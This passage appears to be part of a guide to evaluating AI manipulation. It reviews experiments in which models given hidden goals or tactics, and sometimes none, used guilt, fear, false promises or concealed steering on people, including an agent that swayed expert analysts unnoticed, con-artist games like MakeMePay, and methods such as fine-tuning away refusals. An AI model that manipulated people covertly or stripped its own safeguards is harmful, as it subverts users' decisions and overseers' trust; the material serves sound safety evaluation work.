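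The model may also have been weaker in the health studies. Participants there found it less knowledgeable, less engaging and more repetitive than participants in the other studies did. The researchers think its safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Both explanations are plausible, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The ranking of the three domains therefore partly reflects differences between the three sets of cards. To compare domains properly, an evaluator would need to test the cards beforehand and adjust them until they had about the same effect in each domain.

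Results also differed between at least two of the three countries for every outcome in every domain, and India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. This is further evidence that opinions and actions can change independently, as they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition study. But the country tests combined the groups, so they compare how often people changed their minds or made commitments, not how much the model added. Participants in India might also have been more willing to sign or pay after reading the cards.

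### More tactics without more success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false promises. They had checked this judge against 5,401 annotations by crowd-workers and others by experts and their own team. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of the tested model's replies in the tactics group and 8.8% in the goal-only group, where nobody had told the model to manipulate.

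These are shares of replies. The share of people who saw a cue must have been higher, because each participant had at least five exchanges. If cues appeared independently in each reply, 84% of the tactics group and 37% of the goal-only group would have seen at least one within five replies. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures, but the goal-only group was still exposed to considerable manipulation.

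In the policy studies, the model used cues more than three times as often in the tactics group, yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any outcome. In finance, they differed only in how often beliefs became stronger. In health, more beliefs flipped in the tactics group. The researchers could compare the number of cues with the results only in policy, because they had checked the judge only on policy conversations and so didn't count cues in finance or health.

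A difference that isn't significant may still exist. If the participants were spread evenly over the domains and groups, each group in a domain had about 1,100 people. Only those who started on the other side could flip, perhaps 550 per group, and a study of that size could easily miss a difference of five percentage points. The results do rule out the idea that tripling the number of cues roughly triples the effect.

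Akbulut and colleagues also found mixed correlations between individual cues and the outcomes. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Beliefs were more likely to change in conversations where the model maligned a group of people or made participants doubt their surroundings, such as the sources they relied on. These are the corrected results. After releasing the first version, the team found an error in how it had filtered the data.

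These correlations don't show that guilt fails to work. The researchers did not adjust them for the number they tested. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, of which one or two would appear significant by chance, though the researchers tested fewer because they left out the rarer cues. The direction of cause is also unclear. A model may appeal to guilt because the participant has already refused twice, and guilt would then be associated with failure even if it persuaded a few people who would otherwise have kept refusing. To find out what a tactic does, an evaluator has to assign it at random, for example by telling the model to use false urgency with some randomly chosen participants and not with others.

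Cues did not reliably predict success, so developers cannot skip the expensive part of the test and just count tactics in transcripts. Cue counts are still useful, because Akbulut and colleagues regard a manipulative attempt as a harm in itself. In their view, even a failed attempt subverts the person's ability to decide. They call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. A model that often tries to frighten people but always fails would score high on process harm and zero on outcome harm.

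### Influence that may not be manipulation

As with El-Sayed and colleagues' fitness coach, the outcomes in these studies show influence but not whether it came from manipulation or sound argument. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure persuasive efficacy. It is also unclear whether someone who moved money into the riskier fund was worse off, because neither fund was a bad choice for everyone.

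Comparing the tactics group with the goal-only group doesn't solve the problem, because the goal-only model wasn't an honest persuader. It hid its aim and used manipulative cues in about one reply in eleven. If the two groups do equally well, facts and arguments may account for most of the persuasion in both, or a few cues may have been as effective as many.

*Human Decision-making Is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) describes a smaller experiment in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with the help of one of three AI agents. A neutral agent worked for the participant's benefit, a second had a hidden aim, and a third had the hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics. Both agents with the hidden aim drew people towards the options it favoured more than the neutral agent did, but there was no clear evidence that adding the tactics made an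 agent more effective overall. With fewer than 80 people per agent on average, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage from the tactics.

Unlike cards, a neutral agent gives the control group a conversation too. But an agent with a hidden aim differs from a neutral one in two ways, because it both argues for an option and conceals that it is doing so. An honest advocate might have moved people nearly as far.

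### The analysts and the coin flip

In October 2026, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* described an experiment in which an AI agent had a very large influence on experts without making false claims. The experiment tested whether experts who delegate work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves, as they usually assume. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the details in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They recruited 50 analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data, and asked them to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

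The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, an analyst could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and could include every farm in the cooperative or only those enrolled in the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's diagram of all four decisions. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions required it to stay honest, not falsify data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

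In 86% of cases, the analysts chose the option that the agent favoured. A coin flip decided which option that was, so analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about 50% of the time, whatever they preferred. For example, if every analyst preferred yield per hectare, the agent would still have favoured that option in only about half of the cases. Any agreement well above 50% must therefore come from the agent's influence.

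Researchers can also compare analysts whose agents favoured opposite options. If analysts follow the agent 86% of the time, they choose a given option in 86% of cases when the agent favours it and, on average, in 14% when the agent favours the other one. The difference is 72 percentage points, the estimate Herdağdelen and colleagues report. Each group acts as the control for the other, so the experiment doesn't need a separate group without an agent.

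Eleven other analysts chose to work without the agent. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The agent may not explain this difference, because the 11 had less experience on average and might have made more errors even with it. This is why an evaluator shouldn't let participants pick their own group.

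In another result, analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% serves as a control because it gives an idea of how often people change their minds without any pressure. It is needed to judge how much of the 60% to credit to the agent.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, against 36% when it didn't. In the main analysis, the effect was 17 percentage points with a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that a simpler analysis gave a p-value of 0.037, and that both tests were one-sided, meaning they look for an effect in only one direction and reach significance more easily. The agent had less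 room to sway the recommendation because by then the analysts had calculated the programme's effect and could compare it with a target.

However, those calculations depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme using only the options that the agent had favoured in those decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The result needs confirmation in a new sample, but it suggests that evaluators could miss a model's influence on earlier steps if they record only the final decision and examine only what the model said about it.

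Asking the analysts would not have revealed the agent's influence either. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that none of the analysts suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance. A questionnaire that asks people whether a model influenced them is therefore a poor measure of efficacy.

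Whether any of this was manipulation is debatable. TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual independence. The options were all defensible, and the agent had to tell the truth. But Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as having transparent goals, and this agent's goals were hidden. The agent also seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. The analysts could have asked, but KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

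The experiment can't show how much the concealment mattered, because no analyst worked with an agent that disclosed its preference. If analysts who knew about the coin flip had still followed the agent 80% of the time, the concealment would have contributed little, and the agent's arguments or the analysts' willingness to delegate would explain most of the effect. If they had followed it only 55% of the time, the effect would have depended heavily on the concealment. In either case, the 86% figure is good evidence of influence, although it comes from one task with invented data and an agent that had been told to take sides. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

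### Adding an honest persuader

To isolate manipulation, an evaluator needs a group that talks to an honest persuader. This is a model that argues for the same option as the other models but openly says so, uses accurate facts and sound reasons, and answers questions about the alternative fairly. The subscription test could then have four groups. The percentages here are invented.

| Group | What the model does | Share who choose the promoted plan |
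|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation | Helps the participant decide and takes no side | 25% |
| Honest persuader | Openly promotes one plan with accurate facts and sound reasons | 37% |
| Hidden goal | Makes the same case but conceals that it has a side | 40% |
| Hidden goal and tactic | Also uses false urgency | 45% |

The last group is 20 points above the neutral conversation, but the honest persuader also produces 12 of those points. Hiding the goal adds 3 and false urgency adds 5, so 8 points could count as manipulation. The odds ratio for the last group is about 2.5 compared with the neutral conversation and 1.4 compared with the honest persuader. Both ratios are correct, so an evaluator could alarm or reassure readers by choosing which one to report.

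The neutral group is hard to set up because models have preferences even when nobody assigns them any. When Anthropic's researchers ran their agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. A neutral model might likewise steer most people towards the cheaper subscription plan. The evaluator can correct for this by using the coin flip to promote each plan to half of the participants. Any preference the model already has then helps the promoted plan in one half and hurts it in the other.

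Researchers should also read the honest group's transcripts or check a sample of its claims, because a model can ignore an instruction to be honest, just as the goal-only model used manipulative cues without being told to. A model pushed to persuade may also become less accurate without any instruction to deceive, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. If that happens, the honest group is partly a manipulation group, and the comparison will underestimate what manipulation adds.

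A manipulative tactic can affect people even if the model persuades about as many of them in the manipulative groups as in the honest one. False urgency, for example, leaves less room in the conversation for evidence, so the tactic may win some people over while the missing facts lose others. The evaluator can reduce this problem by requiring the model to present the same core facts in every group and adding the tactic only in the manipulative ones.

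Manipulation could help a model a great deal elsewhere even if it doesn't help in this test. Honest persuasion works best when there are good reasons to offer, and there may be some here because both subscription plans might suit somebody. A more revealing test would promote a plan that is clearly worse, such as one that costs more and provides less. An honest persuader should convince almost nobody to switch to it. If the model with a hidden goal still gets people to switch, good reasons can't explain its success. The stakes have to be small for ethical reasons, but a few cents would be enough to make one plan worse.

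Using questions with correct answers also makes it clear whether the influence made people's answers worse. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. People who saw them were much less likely to admit they didn't know, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. These experiments measured the effect of bad suggestions rather than manipulative tactics.

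An evaluator can also measure how people reached their decision. Before the session ends, participants could be asked for the best reason to choose the other plan, and the evaluator could compare how many in each group can give one. After learning what the model was trying to do, participants could decide whether to keep their choice. Someone who keeps it may be reluctant to admit a mistake, so these answers also need to be compared across groups. If far more people reverse their choice after meeting the manipulative model than after meeting the honest one, that is much better evidence of manipulation than the original switch.

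## Choosing whom the model tries to influence

All of these measures depend on whom the model is trying to influence. In the subscription test, a person chooses the plan. An evaluator could use a program instead and finish in an afternoon, while testing with human participants might take weeks. But the program might give in when a person would refuse, or the reverse, and the evaluator could not detect either error from the scores alone.

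### Four possible targets

The target can be a bot that follows fixed rules, another language model, a person playing a role, or a person acting for themselves.

| Target | What the evaluator controls | Cost | Likely false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | Everything the bot knows, values and responds to | Writing the rules, then almost nothing per run | A persuasive model looks harmless because its methods have no effect on the bot |
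| Another language model | The model version, its instructions and its assigned personality | Computing time | A weak persuader looks dangerous because the target agrees easily |
| Person playing a role | The role's values, knowledge and pretend money | Recruitment and pay | The score is too high or too low because the player has little of their own at stake |
| Person acting for themselves | The topic, the model's instructions and the control group | Recruitment, larger samples, ethical review and debriefing | A real ability goes unnoticed because the stakes are small and people's reactions vary widely |

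A rule-based bot helps evaluators find out why a model succeeds, because they can work out in advance which messages will change the bot's choice. But results with the rational bot in MindGames wrongly suggested that o3 was a poor persuader.

People who play a role can react to tone, flattery and pressure, unlike a bot, but they may not react as they would in their own lives. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people talk with an AI agent that tried to get money from them. They had an imaginary $100, instructions to be careful with it, and a notice that no real money would leave their accounts. A participant might give the money away because it costs nothing, or keep it because the instructions recommend caution, so neither choice is good evidence of what that person would do with their own $100.

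Shen and colleagues made their test more realistic by letting each participant pick a question they might really ask, such as whether to start investing, but this also made the results noisier. The change in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points on the 100-point scale, so an evaluator needs many participants to detect a difference of a few points between two models.

Language-model targets are cheap and nobody gets hurt, so an evaluator can use them to rehearse a fraud that would be unethical to try on a person. It is harder to tell whether the results apply to people, and two games that OpenAI used in its safety tests are a good place to start.

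### MakeMeSay and MakeMePay

In MakeMeSay, the tested model knows a secret codeword and has to get another model, the target, to say it without noticing. If the codeword were "ladder", the tested model might start a conversation about painting a ceiling. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran a 15-round version in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. The tested model wins if the target says the codeword first and then fails to identify it when asked. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and the target has an imaginary $100. The game lasts up to ten rounds and ends early if the target donates or withdraws.

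Neither target has anything to lose, because saying "ladder" does no harm and a language model has no use for $100. MakeMeSay therefore mainly tests whether a model can steer a conversation without revealing its aim, and MakeMePay tests whether it can get another model to announce a payment.

OpenAI (2024) tested its o1 models with both games and published the results in a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model. GPT-4o won 30% of its MakeMeSay games and o1 won 40%, based on 32 games with each of 50 codewords, according to the results quoted in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. In MakeMePay, the target handed over money about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safety measures to o1 and about 11% afterwards, Sherwood News reports. The drop may mean that o1 became less willing, rather than less able, to play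 a con artist.

OpenAI (2025) used the games again when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, a reposted press report, the new model beat OpenAI's other models at both games, with GPT-4o as the target. Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which lists the severe risks it tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators (Fortune, 2025).

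Other researchers still use the games. Inspect Evals offers MakeMeSay and *Make Me Pay*, a version of the other game that works with models from any developer. A trial of 20 MakeMeSay games took just under an hour and produced a win rate of 35%. The person who ran it considered this comparable to the published 30%, but with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests, including both games, on the same 15 models. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average correlation was only 0.25. Three of those eight involve manipulation (the two games and a test of arguing for false claims). The average correlation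 among these three was 0.03, so a model's rank in one is almost no help in predicting its rank in the others.

Refusals cause part of this disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five ordinary persuasion tests but in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. It refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. When they excluded refused and empty attempts from all the tests, the average correlation rose to 0.34, which is still low.

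Different targets can't explain the disagreement, because every test that needed a target used GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers also reran two of the ordinary persuasion tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. The new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83, so the order of the models stayed fairly similar. The researchers did not try a second target in either game.

### How far the target changes the score

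A ranking can stay the same when the target changes, even if the scores change enormously. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model argue for a claim and another report its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The gain is the average rise in position, so it can't exceed six points. A gain of 1 means targets moved one step on average, for example from neutral to slightly in favour.

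They tested seven persuaders on 475 claims, with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, as the target. In a single round, the best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, gained only 0.23 points, equivalent to about one target in four moving up one step while the others did not move. Over three rounds, it gained 1.27 points. An evaluator who ran only the single round might conclude that even strong models hardly persuade anyone.

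Cheng and You then kept DeepSeek-R1 as the persuader and changed the target.

| Target | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

The gain after one round was more than six times as large with Mistral as with Llama, although the persuader and the claims were the same. Llama was the hardest target to persuade in one round, but Qwen was the hardest in three.

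The target can even matter more than the persuader. Llama 3.2 3B, a much weaker model than DeepSeek-R1, gained 1.21 points in one round against Mistral, about five times what DeepSeek-R1 gained against Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone who compared the two gains without checking the targets would wrongly conclude that Llama 3.2 3B is the better persuader. A gain against a simulated target therefore means little unless the evaluator names the target and compares only models that faced the same one.

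Instructions to the target can have a similar effect. In one test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, models try to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. The target plays someone either easy or hard to persuade, and the two versions ranked the models in somewhat opposite orders (−0.30). Each ranking came from only 40 conversations per model, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the result is a good reason to use several personalities and report the results for each separately.

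Three of the nine original tests also had each model play its own target. A model that persuades well but resists persuasion well could then get the same score as one that does neither. Using one fixed target for every model, as Dementaviciute and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Agreement that isn't persuasion

Developers train chat models to be helpful and agreeable, which makes them poor stand-ins for reluctant people. When such a target says "that's a good point", it may have been persuaded, or it may just be responding politely.

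*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) separated these possibilities by measuring both sides of a conversation. The researchers ran 480 debates of 20 rounds each on whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in every combination. They told one model, the persuader, to argue that humans are the main cause, argue that natural processes are, or stay neutral. The other model, the target, had no assigned position. Both models rated the claim after every round, and the researchers aligned the ratings so that 0 means full support for natural causes and 6 means full support for human causation.

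This design can distinguish three outcomes. The target may move towards the persuader's position, which is persuasion. The persuader may keep to its assigned position, which the researchers call persistence. Or either model may move towards the other's position, which they call accommodation.

When Luna debated itself, the average distance between the two positions shrank from 1.47 points to 0.21, mostly because the persuader gave in to the target. The persuader's rating moved by 1.23 points, while the target's moved by only 0.11. An evaluator who measured only the final distance between the positions would have mistaken this for successful persuasion.

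A change in the target's views can also be misleading, so simulated targets need a control conversation just as people do. Across all four combinations, targets moved 0.52 points toward natural causes when the persuader argued for that view. But they moved 0.45 points the same way with a neutral persuader, and 0.26 points even when the persuader argued for human causation. Most of the apparent effect was therefore drift, and the natural-cause persuader moved targets only 0.07 points more than the neutral one.

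The targets' replies during the debates were an even worse guide. In each reply, a model had to accept, reject or ignore the other's argument, and targets accepted 90% of the time. Some of this is unsurprising, because many persuaders were neutral or defended a position that the target already held. But a model can also accept many arguments without changing its rating of the original claim. When the researchers used the replies to track each model's position, moving it one point towards the other model for every acceptance, the result matched the target's separate rating in only about a third of cases.

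In half of the debates, the persuader was also told to manipulate the target. This brought no consistent benefit. The distance between the models shrank by 0.44 points more with the instruction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063), and part of any extra narrowing could come from persuaders giving in. The instruction didn't specify any tactics, so the result doesn't show that particular tactics fail. The study also covers just two models and one topic, on which both models started close to the scientific consensus, so other topics could produce different results.

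*CogManip* has a related weakness. It tested 13 models, each of which advised a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, for a total of 13,000 dialogues. GPT-4o played the user, following a profile of the user's personality and psychological vulnerabilities, and a version of GPT-4o also judged the dialogues. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest manipulation scores, averaging more than 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored much lower, although it was one of the most capable models tested.

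The researchers also averaged the results for each model in each kind of scenario and found a correlation of −0.89 between the manipulation score and the user's resistance. They interpret this as evidence that stronger manipulation had more impact on the user. But the same judge produced both scores from the same transcript, and it had access to the model's private reasoning. If the judge scored resistance lower whenever a dialogue looked manipulative, the two scores would be correlated even if the user had hardly changed. The people who checked the scores were also reading transcripts, not reporting on their own experience as targets.

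Shen and colleagues found that manipulation scores hardly track changes in real people's beliefs. Their result isn't directly comparable with that of *CogManip*, which correlates averages of 200 dialogues, because averaging removes much of the noise. Still, the results differ enough that an evaluator should not use the simulated user's resistance to estimate how well people would resist.

### Do simulated targets react as people do?

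A good simulated target should end up believing roughly what a person would believe after the same conversation. Shen and colleagues had four models predict participants' final beliefs, but this was easier than simulating a target because the models received the full transcript and didn't have to invent the person's replies.

Even so, the models' predictions were of little use for individuals. Predicting the average change for every participant would have produced a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, of about 22 points. GPT-4o's error was 20.0, and the other three models' errors were between 21.3 and 21.9. Information about participants' backgrounds and personalities clearly helped only one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1. Giving a simulated target a detailed biography may therefore add less realism than it seems to.

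The models were better at predicting the average change. GPT-4o underestimated it by 1.3 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B overestimated it by 2.1 and 2.8 points. Errors of this size might be tolerable in a rough estimate of a group's reaction. But they go in different directions, so changing which model simulates the target could look like a change in the persuader's ability.

Another way to make targets more realistic is to give them an explicit rule for changing their minds. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took several such rules from psychology and economics and tested them on evidence from historical criminal trials in London. One of them, Grether's model, extends Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence. With two possibilities, such as guilty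 and innocent, it is

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. When α and β are both 1, the formula is the same as Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance of guilt, or odds of 0.25, and then hears evidence with a strength of 4. The new odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a 50% chance of guilt. A juror who underreacts to evidence might have a β of 0.5, which gives odds of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or a 33% chance. A juror who gives too little weight to their earlier belief might have an α of 0.5, which gives odds of 0.5 × 4 = 2, or a 67% chance.

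Without instructions describing a rule to follow, large models came moderately close to Bayes' rule, whereas people often depart from it in systematic ways. Large models could also follow the other rules when the researchers described them. Small models struggled, although extra training reduced their errors by 26.5% on unseen versions of the rules. Small persuaders were 2.5% to 12% more effective, even against GPT-5 mini, when they had trained against targets with varied rules instead of only Bayesian ones. A test that uses only one kind of simulated target could miss a persuader that does well against people who reason differently.

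These rules describe how people respond to evidence, but much manipulation works in other ways. Someone who pays because a model made them feel guilty may not have changed any belief about the facts, and the formula doesn't represent this. An evaluator could add a rule for guilt, but would need data from people to know how strong to make it.

Few studies have directly compared simulated targets with people. Cheng and You had 45 people read 149 transcripts and judge whether the target's changes of position were reasonable. The readers generally judged them reasonable, but the only target they assessed was Llama 3.1 8B, which changed position far less than Mistral in one round. A reaction can also seem reasonable to a reader who would have reacted differently. Drawing on an earlier review, Dementaviciute and colleagues report that automated tests agree well with people on the quality of arguments,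 but that agreement is mixed on changes in belief or behaviour. No known study runs the same set of current models through MakeMePay with both simulated and human targets.

### What a closed environment hides

Even a perfectly realistic target can't react to a tactic that the rules exclude. In the trial experiments, the court eventually hears all the evidence, so a prosecutor can benefit from the order of the evidence but not from hiding or inventing a witness. A model that was very good at concealment would gain nothing from it there. MakeMePay allows lies but ends after ten rounds, so a model that needed weeks to win someone's trust would score zero.

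A low score is therefore evidence only about what the model can do with the moves the test allows. If a model gets no money in MakeMePay, that suggests it can't talk this target out of money in ten messages, assuming it tried. It might still succeed if it could send a fake invoice or come back the next day.

A model may also leave a tactic unused because the target never gives it a reason to use it. Two of *CogManip*'s 15 strategies, doubling down and denying facts, did not appear in any of the 13,000 dialogues. The researchers think that safety training suppresses such blatant tactics. That may be right, but a model has little reason to deny a fact until someone confronts it, and a polite simulated user may rarely do so in a four-turn conversation. To test this, the evaluator could have some targets challenge the model's claims.

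Closed environments can make a model look more capable than it is as well. The target in a game keeps answering because its instructions require it, whereas a person who receives a suspicious message can delete it, ask a friend or search for the company's name. Before running a test, the evaluator should list the tactics relevant to the harm and check whether the rules allow each one and whether the score would reflect its success. The subscription test might let participants end the chat whenever they like and look up the plans elsewhere.

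### Checking a simulated target against people

An evaluator who wants to use simulated targets can check how far to trust them by testing the same models on people. Both tests should use the same scenario, instructions, conversation length and outcome measure, and each needs its own neutral conversation as a control. The simulated targets should have the same mix of starting opinions as the participants, and ideally at least two different models should play them.

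The following figures are invented. They show, in percentage points, how much more often targets switched subscription plans after talking with each model than after a neutral conversation.

| Model | Effect on simulated targets | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 |
| B | 24 | 12 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 15 | 8 |
| E | 10 | 3 |
| F | 4 | 2 |

To compare the rankings, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, square it and add up the results. Model A is first with simulated targets and fourth with people, so its squared difference is 9. B, C and D each move by one place and add 1 each, while E and F stay where they are. The sum is 12, and for *n* models without ties, Spearman's correlation is

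1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 72/210 ≈ 0.66

This looks encouraging, but with only six models, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite advice to use at least ten models. They calculate that even with 15, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would typically differ from zero by about 0.27.

The sizes of the effects need a separate check. On average, the simulated targets switched about two and a half times as often as people did, with effects of 17.2 and 6.7 points. This ratio varied between models, so an evaluator can't correct for the difference by dividing by the average. A's effect was five times as large on simulated targets as on people, while B's was only twice as large. A may talk in a way that works on language models and not on people. An evaluator who relied on the simulated test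 would worry most about A, although B was twice as effective with people.

Noise in either test can make the rankings look less alike than they are. The evaluator can estimate each test's reliability, which is 1 if there is no noise, by randomly splitting the participants in half, measuring how closely the two halves agree on the models' scores, and adjusting the result for the full sample. Dividing the observed correlation between the tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives a rough estimate of the correlation without noise. If the human test had a reliability of 0.6 and the simulated test 0.95, the correlation of 0.66 would rise to about 0.87. In that case, the evaluator should recruit more participants before rejecting the simulated targets.

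The evaluator should repeat the comparison with people for each new generation of models. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the average correlation between tests was 0.35 for the ten models they ran on their own computers, most of them small, but zero for the five frontier models. They compared automated tests with one another rather than with people, but their result is a reason not to assume that a test that ranks older models well will also rank the newest ones well. Between comparisons, the evaluator should keep using the same version of the target model. If its developer withdraws that version, the replacement needs a new comparison with people.

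Each new generation of models also provides a fair test of the calibration. Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator can use the simulated results to write down a prediction of how each new model will affect people. If the predictions are accurate, simulated targets can replace people in more of the routine testing. If only the predicted ranking of the models is correct, simulated targets can still help the evaluator choose which models to test on people. If the ranking is wrong too, simulated targets can still reveal faults in the test itself, such as confusing instructions, but their scores should not count as evidence about people.

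## Bringing out the model's full ability, including by fine-tuning

Suppose an evaluator runs the subscription test on an ordinary chat model, and no more people switch plans than after a neutral conversation. The model may be unable to manipulate anyone. But it may also have refused to invent a deadline, added so many caveats that nobody felt hurried, or followed a poor strategy because it had no better one. A determined user could get around these obstacles by rewording the request, switching to a version without safeguards or supplying a plan, so the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

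Elicitation means using prompting, tools or training to try to make a model show the most it can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets the standard as the score a model could reach if testers enhanced it about as much as a motivated bad actor would. This leaves no clear stopping point, because further improvement is always possible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has a similar standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and match them to the abilities of likely misusers. These methods include prompting, tools and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples.

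### From a better prompt to a training run

The table lists seven ways to elicit manipulation, roughly in order of effort. Each one tests a different explanation for a low score.

| What the evaluator adds | Explanation of a low score that it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| A clear goal and several strategies to try | The model didn't pursue the goal or had no good plan |
| Worked examples | The model misunderstood the task or never made the right opening moves |
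| A helpful-only model | The model refused or hedged |
| Tools and information | The model lacked facts or means that a misuser would have |
| Selection among several replies | The model writes persuasive replies only some of the time |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model needs many examples before it adopts a successful approach |
| Training on a reward for persuasion | The model needs practice and feedback to find out what works |

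Clear instructions take almost no effort to write, but the best ones are hard to guess. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned eight instructions in their 2025 political experiments. When they told models only to be as persuasive as possible, opinions moved by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. An instruction to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Two methods from research on persuasion, appealing to a person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction. An evaluator who tried only one of those two methods could have concluded that strategy instructions don't help.

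A worked example can help when a hint does not, as happened with o1-preview in MindGames. The examples should come from scenarios outside the test, or the model may just repeat lines that worked before.

A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends using such models to estimate the upper limit of risk, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's zeros in MakeMeSay came from refusals, so its ability is unknown. Hedging is harder to spot than refusal and may have contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's weak results in the health studies. The evaluator should also test the released version, since the difference between the two scores shows how effective the safeguards are.

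Outside evaluators often have no access to a helpful-only version of a model. If the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, evaluators can try to remove its refusals by fine-tuning, but this can damage the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers to safety prompts, and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Before concluding that a model without refusals is bad at manipulation, evaluators should read some of its replies and check that it hasn't lost its general abilities.

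Testers should give the model the tools and information that someone misusing it would have. A fraudster might have a customer's purchase history, a search engine and several days to send messages. More information doesn't always help, though. Tailoring messages to individuals added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, even when they trained models on personal data.

### Choosing the most persuasive of several replies

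A language model usually gives a different reply each time it receives the same message. If one reply in ten is excellent, a participant who sees a single reply will usually get a weaker one. If the model writes 12 replies, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%, and with 20 it is 88%. But the extra replies help only if there is a way to identify the best one.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores possible outputs, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment. It learned to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's belief would change. In the second experiment, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. The third experiment used 20 candidates.

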